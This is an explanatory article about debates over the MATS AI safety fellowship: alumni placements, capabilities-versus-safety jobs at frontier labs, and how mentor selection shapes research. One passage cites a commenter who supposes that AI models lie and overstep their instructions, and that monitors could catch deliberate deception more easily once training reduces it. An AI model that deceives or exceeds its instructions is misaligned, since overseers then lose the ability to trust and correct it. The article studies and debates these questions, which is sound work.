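# Debates over MATS's effects on the AI safety field and frontier labs

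## What MATS is and where its fellows go afterwards

MATS is a research fellowship for people entering AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It started in late 2021 as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, and an independent charity now runs it in Berkeley, California, and in London. Each fellow (called a "scholar" in older documents) spends about three months on a research project under a mentor, an established researcher who may work at an AI company, a university or a non-profit. By September 2026, 631 people had taken part, according to MATS's home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

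MATS trains a lot of people for a small field. In early 2024 its staff estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers, and their own cohort that winter had 63 fellows. Because so many newcomers pass through one programme, people in the field argue about whether it adds to the effort to make AI safe or mainly trains staff for the companies that build the most powerful systems. Most of the argument has taken place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where AI safety researchers discuss their work.

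### How the fellowship works

MATS currently offers seven tracks. The Empirical track covers experiments with AI models. The others cover theory, strategy and forecasting, policy, computer security, biosecurity, and founding new organisations. Within a track, applicants choose among streams. A stream is the set of places and projects that a mentor or team of mentors offers.

According to MATS, selection takes several months. Applicants first submit written answers and take a 20-minute reasoning test. In the Empirical track, those who advance are then tested on coding and research taste (judgement about which questions deserve work). Next, applicants rank the streams they want to join. Mentors read the applications to their own streams, often interview applicants or set them a trial task, and rank the ones they want to supervise. MATS uses both sets of rankings to decide its offers, so fellows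 arrive with a supervisor and work within that supervisor's research agenda.

For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS pays a stipend of $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. Fellows on technical tracks can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, and fellows on other tracks up to $8,000. Besides a mentor, each fellow has a research manager on MATS's staff who helps them plan the project and get past obstacles. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow reported two hours of contact a week with their mentor. In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni, 72% named mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant one, and 82% said the same of the other fellows.

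After the main programme, fellows can apply for a funded research extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS told applicants for summer 2026 that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension. The fellowship therefore lasts nine months or more for most fellows.

The cohorts have grown steadily. After the 63 fellows of winter 2023–24, MATS's *summer 2025* cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the programme, was planning for 120 fellows in summer 2026 when he spoke to the podcast host Nathan Labenz that January, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Later in 2026 MATS added an autumn cohort of ten weeks, which brought the number of cohorts to three a year. With it came two of the seven tracks, Biosecurity and Founding & Field-Building. (Field-building means recruiting, training and connecting people to work on AI safety.)

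In August 2026 MATS also announced a Residency for experienced researchers, with up to 30 places a year, each lasting 6 to 24 months. The people it invited to apply included "MATS alumni temporarily unable to join a frontier lab". This suggests that MATS regards a job at a frontier lab as an ordinary next step for alumni, though it doesn't show how many take one.

### The terms of the debate

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Capabilities work mainly aims to make AI systems more powerful or useful. Safety work mainly aims to reduce the risks from AI, no matter who employs the researcher. Researchers at frontier labs may do either, and some jobs mix the two.

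MATS has its own terms for three types of researcher. They come from 31 interviews with researchers, funders and heads of organisations, which yams, Jones and colleagues conducted for MATS in 2024. *Connectors* link theory to experiment and open up new research agendas. *Iterators* advance existing agendas by running experiments in quick succession. *Amplifiers* know enough to do research themselves but contribute most as managers and communicators who help a team grow. Safety teams at frontier labs mostly wanted experienced Iterators, because they had long backlogs of experiments to run. Few employers of any kind wanted more Connectors. According to The Cognitive Revolution, demand had begun to shift away from Iterators by January 2026, as organisations grew and AI coding agents took over some of the engineering.

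The dispute goes back to at least May 2023, when Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, set out three criticisms of programmes trying to grow the field quickly. The criticisms were that these programmes might produce more aspiring researchers than there were jobs or further training places, that they might draw talented people into AI who then advanced capabilities, and that they might dilute the field's thinking by bringing in people who were naive or deferred too much to others. Kidd called these "real and important concerns" and answered each one.

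On jobs, Kidd pointed out that alumni had already created jobs for others by starting teams such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He also counted alumni who returned to academia or industry as successes if they did more safety-relevant work there or picked up skills for a later safety job. That is a generous standard, which matters when interpreting the results MATS reports. On capabilities, he argued that most fellows would have gone into AI anyway, since the typical fellow was already a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject. He thought it "very unlikely" that a cohort would produce even one to five capabilities researchers.

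The worry about deference was that fellows would adopt their mentors' assumptions without examining them. In the comments under the post, MATS wrote that it trained fellows to identify the danger their research addressed and reason backwards from it to a project. It explained its growth by saying that it expected powerful AI fairly soon and wanted many lines of safety research to run in parallel, "as much as is prudent". Its staff wrote that slower and more careful growth would make sense if there were more time.

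### Early evidence on placements

Before a career fair in early 2024, MATS asked its fellows which organisations they wanted to meet. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI drew the most interest. Only 23 of the 63 fellows answered, and the question was about invitations to a fair, so the result is at most evidence of ambitions. MATS staff attributed the interest in these labs partly to the fact that many fellows were working on subjects in which the labs had the leading teams.

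The alumni survey MATS ran later that year is better evidence. It covered the first four cohorts, the last of which took place in summer 2023, and 72 alumni replied, a 46% response rate. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (roughly, getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and keeping them safe even if they don't). Another 29% did alignment research independently, which brings the total to the 78% in alignment work that MATS reported. Only one person (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities".

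An erratum to the report shows how much that last figure depends on a few responses. An earlier version listed five alumni in capabilities work. MATS removed two who had not finished the programme before winter 2023–24. Two of the remaining three had answered in September 2024, too late to be counted in the statistics. Including them would raise the share from 1.4% to about 4%.

In the erratum's job descriptions, one of the three wrote "Pretraining team at Anthropic" and another wrote "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Pretraining is the stage in which a language model acquires its general abilities from huge amounts of text, so working on it is clearly capabilities work. The third described "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator but had still chosen the capabilities category.

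### What the recent figures measure

The more recent figures come mostly from recruitment notices and forum comments. MATS told applicants for summer 2026 that about 80% of alumni worked in AI safety or security, and Eric Dhan, of its operations staff, specified which alumni the figure covered. Kidd gave two estimates in the comments under his *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). In March 2026 he added a ratio of safety roles to capabilities roles, based on MATS data that tracks alumni's careers over time. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis from outside MATS, Christopher Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS. When a reader asked how many worked for frontier labs, Clay gave an estimate.

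| Source | Figure | Out of whom | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhan, for summer 2026 applicants | 80% | Alumni who finished before 2025 | Work "directly in AI safety/security" |
| Kidd, late 2025 | 22% | All alumni | Safety work at for-profit companies |
| Kidd, late 2025 | About 2% | All alumni | Capabilities work at frontier labs |
| Kidd, March 2026 | 8 to 1 | Alumni in either kind of role | Safety roles for each capabilities role |
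| MATS, about September 2026 | 75% | Alumni from before 2026 | Work in alignment, transparency and security |
| Clay | 4.5% | People from nine fellowships | Frontier-lab jobs outside explicit safety teams |

These numbers are not interchangeable, though people quote them as if they were. Kidd first wrote that 27% of alumni did safety work at frontier labs, then made two corrections. The 27% was a share of the alumni in safety work, which makes it 22% of all alumni, and the employers were for-profit companies in general. These include startups such as Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. The share of all alumni who do safety work at frontier labs is therefore below 22%, but Kidd did not say how far below.

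Kidd's two capabilities figures could both be right. His earlier 2% covers only frontier labs. His later ratio was eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities, so if 80% of alumni do safety work, about 10% work in capabilities. Another 8% might therefore do capabilities work at startups, at other technology companies or in universities. The 10% is a rough inference, because the 80% and the ratio may not refer to the same group of alumni, and Kidd did not define a capabilities role when he gave the ratio.

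The ratio of 8 to 1 is still much less favorable to MATS than the 2024 survey, which found about 56 people in alignment work for each one in capabilities. Some of the difference may reflect a real change in where fellows go. Some of it probably reflects better counting, since career records can include people who would ignore a survey, and in that case the 2024 figure was too favorable from the start. A 10% share in capabilities would also mean about six people from a cohort of 63, more than the one to five that Kidd had thought very unlikely in 2023.

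Clay's estimate does not settle whether 2% or 10% is closer. His 4.5% is around 30 of the 647 profiles, 218 of which came from MATS. The share among MATS profiles could be anywhere from zero to about 14%, depending on how many of the 30 were MATS fellows. They seem unlikely to be spread evenly across the fellowships in his dataset, since several of the others train people for policy or journalism. A job outside a lab's safety teams is also not necessarily capabilities work, because labs employ lawyers, policy staff and security engineers. Clay used AI tools to extract the data, judged by eye who worked in AI safety, and asked readers to treat the results as directional.

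The drop from 80% to 75% does not establish that a smaller share of alumni stay in the field, because the newer figure adds everyone who finished in 2025 and MATS changed its description of the work from "AI safety/security" to "AI alignment, transparency, and security". The 75% figure is the most current and has a clear denominator, but it does not show how many of the remaining quarter are doing doctorates, government jobs, capabilities work or something else.

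MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. An unsigned analysis of the programme's selection data broke these down by cohort in May 2026, but it does not define its "frontier lab" column, which contains values that cannot be placement rates. For one recent group of 18 respondents, it lists 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs. The analyst cautioned that respondents had opted in, that engaged and successful alumni were over-represented, and that the results were best read as an upper bound on MATS's impact.

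The same problem affects any voluntary survey of alumni. More than half of those from the first four cohorts did not answer in 2024. Someone who has left the field, or who expects disapproval for joining a capabilities team, has less reason to reply than someone with a new safety job to report. The survey therefore probably overstates the share of alumni working in safety, but nobody has published a follow-up of non-respondents that would show by how much.

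Alumni label their own jobs, which adds a different uncertainty. The alumnus who combined alignment with pretraining at Anthropic picked the capabilities category, but a colleague with identical duties might have picked alignment. People also change roles. In 2024, MATS staff mentioned an alumnus who had joined a lab's capabilities team and transferred to safety projects as soon as possible. A survey taken a few months earlier or later would have put that person in a different category, and a survey could just as easily miss a transfer from safety to capabilities.

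Even a perfect count of jobs would not show what the same people would have done without MATS. If Kidd was right that most fellows were headed for AI anyway, some of those now in capabilities would have ended up there without the programme, and some of those in safety might have too. One alumnus told MATS in the 2024 survey that a career in technical research would have been unlikely without the programme, and put the chance that this change was for the better at under 70%.

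## Does MATS help frontier labs build more powerful AI?

Critics worry that MATS speeds up the development of powerful AI and leaves less time to make it safe. Part of their concern is that some alumni take capabilities jobs. More alumni hold safety jobs at the labs, and some critics think those jobs do harm as well.

### The critics' case

A training programme can do harm most directly by preparing someone who then works on capabilities. A former recruiter for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, described such a case in the comments under *AI safety undervalues founders*. The recruiter talked to participants at AI safety workshops between 2018 and 2020. One participant seemed uninterested in AI safety at first but had decided to work on it by the end. A few months later that person left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI,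 and was still doing so in late 2025. The recruiter said this was their most obvious effect on any participant.

The recruiter called this "paradoxical impact", though they guessed that the workshops did more good than harm. They argued that changing people's careers is risky because recruiters have very little information. A recruiter may spend a few hours with someone who then spends years on work the recruiter can't control, and the people who are easiest to persuade may also be the most confused about strategy. We can't tell from one case how often this happens. MATS also differs from the workshops because, if Kidd is right, most of its fellows were already heading for careers in AI.

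Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, also objected to safety jobs at the labs. In the same thread he wrote that "scaling the field" mostly meant "shoveling talent into" frontier labs, where people came under pressure to "drastically understate the difficulty and risks". In his view, the most safety researchers have achieved is evidence of how hard alignment is. A researcher who joins a lab and plays down the danger would undo that achievement.

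Habryka also doubted that the labs' alignment work helps with the problem that worries him most, controlling AI far more capable than people. He claimed, without offering measurements, that Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was "basically as aligned" as Anthropic's models and as likely to be safe if scaled up to superintelligence. If he is right, Anthropic's safety work has done little for long-term safety, though it may still have made products more useful. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* similarly argues that alignment techniques can help companies turn models into products. It adds that managers can order safety staff to do work they did not join to do.

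Habryka was also concerned about startups that sell training environments, which are simulated settings, such as a mock website or office, where an AI model practises tasks and is scored. He predicted that young people encouraged to found an AI safety organisation would by default end up making "vaguely safety-adjacent" environments for big labs. He imagined founders selling a Wikipedia navigation exercise as a way to reduce false statements by models, though he would call it a plain capabilities improvement. He guessed that such companies make things worse but said he was not confident.

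The broadest criticism is of field-building as a whole. Habryka suggested that the central examples of AI safety founders are the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. In a March 2026 discussion, another commenter argued that field-building has probably been "strongly net negative to date" if those companies count as its results, but wasn't sure that they should.

All three companies are older than MATS, so the programme did not cause their founding. They matter as a precedent because one ambitious recruit can have more effect than everyone else in a cohort. Kidd says about 10% of MATS alumni have founded something. He thinks it is hard for most safety startups to do significant harm, but accepts that a new frontier AI company would be an exception.

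### The defenders' case

Kidd's main reply is that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, so each new person makes more difference in safety. In 2023 he estimated that it would take 5 to 10 new median capabilities researchers to cancel the good done by one new fellow in safety. He reasoned that most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation" and that safety had more easy problems left to solve. By March 2026 he thought this break-even ratio was probably closer to 100, though he said that 10 wasn't crazy.

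A commenter in the March discussion illustrated the reasoning with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half of the programme's graduates went into capabilities. This is good news only if the ratio matters more than the number of capabilities researchers. Someone who thinks that safety researchers are making no progress on the hardest problems would conclude that the programme had only added 500 people who shorten the time left.

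Kidd's ratio also compares median researchers, and alumni who work on capabilities may not be close to the median. Two such alumni in MATS's 2024 survey data described work on pretraining at Anthropic. People whom a leading lab hires to train its main models probably advance capabilities more than most capabilities researchers do, so it would take fewer of them to offset one safety researcher's work.

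Defenders also argue that the safety field has to keep pace with the labs. Habryka had objected to picturing the situation as a race between the two. Kidd answered that AI companies growing two- to threefold a year was bad for the world, but that safety falling behind was also bad. He wants to lower the "alignment tax", the extra cost or loss of performance that a developer accepts to make a model safe. Companies are more likely to adopt a safety method with a low alignment tax, and governments can more easily require it.

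In his January 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd conceded a lot to the critics, saying that "all safety work is capabilities work." The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Researchers intended it partly as a safety method, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell and drew far more money into AI. Kidd was "50-50" on whether this work had sped up capabilities unnecessarily. He thought someone else would soon have developed the method anyway.

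The only way Kidd could imagine doing safety research with no effect on capabilities until the end was in a secret laboratory with enormous resources and completely loyal staff, which he thought would be very difficult. He also expected commercial pressure to push out any safe system that performed much worse than its rivals. He concluded that people who care about safety have to help make powerful AI both safe and competitive, preferably under strict international rules. He still called the race between the labs "very reckless" and said that slowing it was ultimately a job for governments.

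It's less clear that this reasoning requires alumni to work at frontier labs, because the case for being at one depends on what they would study there. Kidd said more capable models had made some safety research possible, including experiments in which models debate each other. But he said researchers could do excellent work on the inner workings of models using freely available ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek. He saw a stronger case for frontier models in research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one.

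Asya Bergal responded to the argument that field-building helped bring about the labs. Bergal works on a team that funds MATS at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work. She argued that anyone who blames field-building for the labs must also credit it with the wider movement to prevent AI catastrophes. She thought that without either, the world would not have gained much time and would be facing the risks "more blindly". She expected any future acceleration from field-building to be much smaller, because so much money and talent now goes into AI for other reasons.

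Habryka likewise argued that benefits should be counted as broadly as costs. He particularly valued the movement's long public record of concern about AI, which gives people somewhere to turn as they try to understand the situation. But he found it "pretty plausible" that field-building had been strongly harmful overall, and he did not defend every programme. As a rough test, he asked whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI, or to positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. A programme that sends many people to the labs does badly on that test, even if they take safety jobs there.

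### The bet on training environments

When Habryka warned about training-environment startups, Kidd replied that he knew of only two that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that "many more" would appear in the next one to two years, or by late 2027 at the latest.

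The market has grown since then. In July, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reported that people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had invested in Bespoke Labs. In October, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered a startup that builds simulated workplaces for AI agents. These deals support Habryka's view that the business is attractive, but they don't settle the bet, which was about startups that grow out of AI safety. Settling it would require a count based on the founders' backgrounds, and no such count seems to be public.

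People also disagree about whether these companies do harm. One commenter thought safety-related environments were good on balance, arguing that if training makes models lie and overstep their instructions less often, monitors can treat the remaining cases as more suspicious and catch deliberate deception more easily. The commenter admitted that better-behaved models could also make labs look more competent than they are and prevent some useful warning shots. Habryka accepted that a few environments might help but expected labs to use most of them as general training data.

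### Safety jobs at the labs

In *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, updated in May 2024, the career advice charity 80,000 Hours said "it's complicated" and that the answer depends on the role, the company and the person. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is much more critical. It argues that the labs mainly produce capabilities research, and that people who plan to do only safety work there misunderstand the labs' priorities.

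In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained at length why he took such a job. He had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years and left to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He thought labs were unusually well placed to do certain useful things, such as setting a good example in testing for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting regulation. He believed Anthropic did more good than harm in expectation, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He did not think his decision had to rest on that, because a person could do good work inside an organisation that did harm overall.

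Carlsmith took seriously the objections that Anthropic adds to the race between labs and that it has hired so many safety researchers that it could encourage group-think and make people less willing to criticise it. Other objections were that employees may censor themselves or gradually adopt their colleagues' views, and that the public may read a respected researcher's decision to join as an endorsement. He arranged to publish without Anthropic's approval unless he was writing about his work there. He also wrote that the technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence.

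Readers on LessWrong pressed Carlsmith about his shares in the comments. One asked why someone who might have to judge a model unsafe should stand to lose a lot of money by saying so. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider later, partly to donate and partly for personal reasons such as financial security. An Anthropic employee said they had never noticed their own shares affecting what they argued for inside the company, and another reader objected that people don't notice all their biases. The employee was more worried about the influence of colleagues and of a stable, high-status job, which is close to the pressure Habryka described.

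If such pressure exists, some employees have spoken out despite it. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). Two months later Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly supported parts of what he said, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, whom Kidd has named as a MATS mentor, wrote that "the more senior the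 employee, the more concerned they are".

These statements count against the idea that safety staff at labs generally hide the danger. They are weaker evidence about junior staff, who have less standing and more to lose. Anthropic's chief executive also signed the July statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees' signatures on it are therefore weak evidence that they can contradict their employer.

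Coxon criticized Anthropic for a different reason than Habryka did, saying that staff there understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, honest safety researchers could still do harm by helping a company continue racing.

### A worked example

A rough calculation shows which of these disagreements matter most. Based on the placement figures, out of 100 alumni, 80 work in safety, including 22 at for-profit companies, and 10 work in capabilities. The calculation leaves out the other 10 and counts the good done by a safety researcher outside the for-profit companies as one unit.

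With a break-even ratio of 1:10, the ten capabilities researchers cancel one unit. With a ratio of 1:100, they cancel a tenth of a unit. The total then depends almost entirely on the 22:

| Effect of each of the 22 | Total at 1:10 | Total at 1:100 |
|---|---|---|
| As much good as an outside safety researcher | 79 | 79.9 |
| No effect | 57 | 57.9 |
| As much harm as an outside researcher does good | 35 | 35.9 |
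| 2.6 times as much harm | About 0 | About 0 |

The total turns negative only if each of the 22 does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as an outside safety researcher does good. The capabilities jobs alone would cancel the work of all 80 safety researchers only if each did eight units of harm. These figures illustrate why the value of safety work at labs matters more than the number of alumni in capabilities, but they are not an estimate of MATS's impact.

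The break-even ratio is a judgement, because nobody has measured the harm done by a typical capabilities researcher or the good done by a typical safety researcher. Kidd, who helps run the programme, raised his estimate at least tenfold in three years without publishing a calculation. A critic could reasonably choose a much less favourable ratio. But even at 1:1, the ten capabilities jobs would cancel only ten units, and the threshold for the 22 would fall from 2.6 to about 2.2.

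Other assumptions move the threshold further. The 22 include people at startups such as Goodfire. If only half of them work at frontier labs and the rest do as much good as outside researchers, each of the 11 at the labs would have to do about six units of harm. But the example also credits MATS with every alumnus's career. If half of the 58 outside researchers would have found equally good safety jobs anyway, while all 22 owe their positions to MATS, the threshold drops to about 1.3. And if outside safety research does very little good, as some critics believe, each of the 22 would need to do only a little harm to reach even the 2.6 threshold.

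The calculation also uses averages, so it isn't a rebuttal to the argument about how the labs were founded. One alumnus who started a successful frontier lab could do more harm than the other 99 do good, and one who solved a central safety problem could do enough good to outweigh the harm from all the capabilities jobs.

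## How mentors shape which research gets done

MATS chooses its mentors, and fellows work within those mentors' agendas, so the choice of mentors influences what many new AI safety researchers learn to work on. Critics say MATS has dropped mentors who worked on the hardest problems and now favours short experiments that impress employers.

### How an agenda becomes a fellow's project

Researchers who want to mentor send MATS an expression of interest. In winter 2023–24 the programme's executives judged these themselves. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, lists the questions the executives asked, including how much an agenda would reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and whether it might lead to a new approach if current ones failed. The executives also asked what each prospective mentor would do without MATS, because someone with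 a steady supply of students might gain little from the programme. MATS now relies heavily on a committee of experts for these decisions.

MATS has become much more selective about mentors. Kidd wrote in the comments under *AI safety undervalues founders* that it accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026. The range of research once depended on who applied, but it now depends much more on what the selection committee finds promising.

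MATS has also decided how many fellows each mentor gets. In winter 2023–24 it couldn't afford all the fellows its mentors wanted, so its executives allocated places where they thought an extra fellow would be most valuable. An experienced mentor could get four places before a newer one got any.

Mentors differ in how much freedom they give fellows. In MATS's *Summer 2026* list of streams, mentors building cybersecurity tests assign the project's direction and leave the tactics to fellows. The mentor of a stream on agent foundations (here, a mathematical and philosophical study of when people can justifiably trust AI) lets the topic emerge from discussion and aims to settle it by the second week. Among summer 2023 fellows, about a quarter reported complete creative control, another quarter worked on an assigned project or picked one from a list, and the rest were in between.

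Mentors also rank the applicants they want, though in summer 2026 they chose from a pool MATS had already sorted. *Stream–applicant matching*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's selection data, describes how language models scored applications. For the Empirical track, research skills made up half of the total score. The formula cut that half by 15% if an applicant's experience was only adjacent to the streams they had applied to, and by 40% if it was distant. Applicants with unusual backgrounds could still get in, but the formula favoured people who had already done work similar to their prospective mentors' work.

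Fellows then publish on these agendas, and some come back as mentors. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, is both an alumnus and a mentor. In winter 2023–24 alumni also graded the research plans that fellows had to write.

MATS's early choice of a mentor can matter for years. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is known for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by working out what its internal parts do. Kidd recalled that when he first approached Nanda about mentoring, Nanda had published relatively few papers and had little experience supervising people. By the time MATS advertised its summer 2026 streams, Nanda had worked with about 60 fellows. Kidd now considers him one of the most effective mentors in AI safety and says he would make the same bet again.

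Rocket and colleagues at MATS worried that backing too many mentors with one style of research might "unintentionally steer the composition" of the small AI safety field.

### Does MATS depend on a few mentors?

The number of fellows per mentor has fallen by more than two-thirds since 2023:

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 3.2 or 2.7 |
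| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

MATS had 15 mentors in summer 2023, ten of whom had mentored in the previous cohort. The number grew the following winter, although the retrospective for winter 2023–24 gives 20 mentors in its summary and names 23 in the main text. Only seven of those 23 had mentored at MATS before. MATS had more people to choose from by summer 2025, when 115 prospective mentors applied.

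The largest streams are well above the average size, however. In winter 2023–24 Nanda supervised ten of the 63 fellows, while 22 other mentors shared the remaining 53, about 2.4 each. By early 2026 MATS had trained 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors, an average of fewer than 4.5 fellows per mentor over four years. If Nanda's figure of about 60 counts fellows in the same way, he had supervised around 13% of all MATS fellows.

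Nanda also influences people who never become his fellows, because candidates go through a separate training period before he makes his final choice. In late 2023 he accepted 30 people into this training and took ten of them into the main programme. For summer 2026 he planned a five-week online phase for about 32 candidates, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025). Arthur Conmy, who has written with Nanda about their team's strategy at DeepMind, told applicants he would interview some of the candidates Nanda couldn't take.

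Another weakness of the falling ratio is that many of the mentors work together. In summer 2026 a group of them formed a "megastream" with a single application. At the start of the programme, Anthropic runs a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and other organisations pitch projects. Fellows try some out for about a week and then submit their preferences. Whoever pitched a project becomes its main mentor. MATS's *Autumn 2026* list describes an "Anthropic Stream" in almost the same terms.

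MATS's growth from 15 mentors to 100 doesn't mean it has nearly seven times as many independent views about what to study, because many mentors work at Anthropic and share infrastructure and often projects. An Anthropic researcher who takes one fellow from the pitch session counts as one mentor, as does a mathematician who runs a stream alone. The Anthropic stream is still fairly broad, with projects on supervising models, securing them, and studying their internals and welfare.

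MATS names the frontier labs Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among its mentors' employers, along with government institutes and non-profits, but there seems to be no public count of how many mentors come from each. The descriptions show only that lab researchers run some of the largest streams. MATS also tells applicants that people in the Anthropic stream often go on to safety research at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI, so mentors may influence where fellows work as well as what they study.

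Fellows value the mentoring, according to the 2024 alumni survey. The winter 2023–24 fellows rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% called mentorship the most valuable element of the program. These ratings are good evidence that mentors help people learn to do research, but much weaker evidence that the mentors have chosen the right problems, which a newcomer can rarely judge after three months.

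Mentors also benefit, which is part of how the programme multiplies their influence. When Rocket and colleagues asked mentors how they benefited, one of the most common answers was that mentoring advanced their own projects. But almost all said that supervising another fellow would slow their own work, which gives them a reason to choose fellows who can contribute to it quickly.

### The dispute over dropped mentors

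A commenter whom Kidd called Jeremy made the sharpest criticism. He wrote under Kidd's post on founders that MATS had got rid of nearly every technical alignment mentor who worked on "real problems" and had brought in many new ones whose problems were "useless but easy". About five hours later, he added a note saying that his criticism was very low-effort, offered no argument and had received too many upvotes.

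Kidd replied that Jeremy was referring to two mentors. Both had received a lot of support from PIBBSS, another fellowship, and one had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a junior researcher. Kidd said that both did important research and that the decision had been difficult. MATS had considered feedback from past fellows and the advice of its selection committee, which included experts in the mentors' field. It also offered to help both mentors hire. Jeremy confirmed that he meant these two and said he didn't know the details.

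He then softened his view of MATS considerably. He called it the most impressively well-run organisation he had come across and said it supported good research overall. But he maintained his main point, that most of the alignment field has the wrong priorities and that Kidd has a responsibility to do better than the field. He did not accept deferring to a committee as an excuse. He acknowledged that Kidd and his colleagues were willing to defend their choices on the merits, which he thought was the right kind of answer.

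Two cases are weak evidence for a claim about nearly all such mentors, though they could be most of them if Jeremy thinks very few people work on the real problems. MATS still includes theoretical work. Besides the agent foundations stream, the summer 2026 list includes the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that wants fellows with strong mathematics to help explain the behaviour of neural networks. Jeremy and much of the field would disagree about whether these streams address the "real problems".

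His point about committees is harder to answer. If most experts underrate a line of research, a committee of respected experts will probably underrate it too. Habryka had raised a related concern earlier in the thread. He argued that MATS's biggest problem was that almost nobody on its staff was a great researcher or even tried to do the kind of work the programme cultivates. Staff without that experience would struggle to overrule a mistaken committee.

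Kidd acknowledged that choosing a committee "necessarily entails some bias" and invited people to nominate members. When another commenter worried that the labs and the main funder were setting the field's direction, he described several safeguards. MATS puts people with divergent views on the committee and accepts some mentors as "diversity picks". Anyone involved must declare conflicts of interest, including working at the same organisation, collaborating often, or having a romantic relationship. Kidd expected MATS to become less likely to favour fashionable agendas as it grew, if it kept to these practices.

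The conflict rules should limit favouritism, but they do little about experts who sincerely share the same assumptions. Diversity picks address that problem more directly. To judge how well these picks work, outsiders would need to know which mentors MATS accepted for diversity, how many fellows each received, and which mentors it turned down.

### From theory to experiments

Kidd agrees with his critics that the research has changed, but he thinks the change is an improvement. He described an "increasing pivot" from theoretical mentors and agendas to empirical ones. He said he would bet that the average fellow now spends much more time on machine-learning experiments, and less on reading about AI safety strategy, than three years earlier.

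Part of the disagreement is about what mentors look for. Habryka suspected that mentors' ratings of their fellows had risen because more mentors now wanted little besides machine-learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct and called it "a feature, not a bug". Many mentors care most about whether a fellow can carry out research, and Kidd said that even the technical mentors Habryka admires mostly think strategic judgement can be learned on the job. Habryka partly agreed, but added that many mentors who do good research don't know what matters most for the field, so a fellow can't count on learning it from them.

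If Habryka is right, the programme could train excellent experimenters who never ask whether their experiments address the main danger. Kidd's position depends on enough of the mentors' agendas being worth pursuing. He listed several that he thought could absorb many more people, including research on controlling untrusted AI and on making freely available models safe. He conceded that the share of fellows suited to creating new agendas seemed to have fallen, although he thought the number of such fellows had generally grown as the programme expanded. He said mentors may come to value strategic knowledge more as AI takes over some of the experimental work.

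### Shallow projects and careers

After walking around a recent cohort's poster session, one MATS mentor wrote that a large majority of the projects seemed to be fairly "shallow" investigations. He accepted that nobody can finish deep scientific work in three months, but on a quick look he saw few projects heading in that direction.

The mentor blamed incentives. Even if a mentor wants fellows to spend their time thinking, a fellow's career benefits most from a project that outsiders can easily judge. He contrasted this with his own 2017 internship, when he mostly sat and thought about AI safety for three months. He produced some blog posts and nothing that would have impressed an employer, but he believed the time helped him think more deeply afterwards. For his latest group at MATS, he tried to pick people who would be happy to do the same.

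Some evidence supports his explanation. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, more than 60% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. According to the megastream's description for applicants, fellows who continue their projects after the programme usually become first or joint first authors of a paper. An applicant with no technical background wrote in the thread that finding mentors with room for open-ended thinking had been "incredibly difficult", because most seemed to want to test very specific hypotheses.

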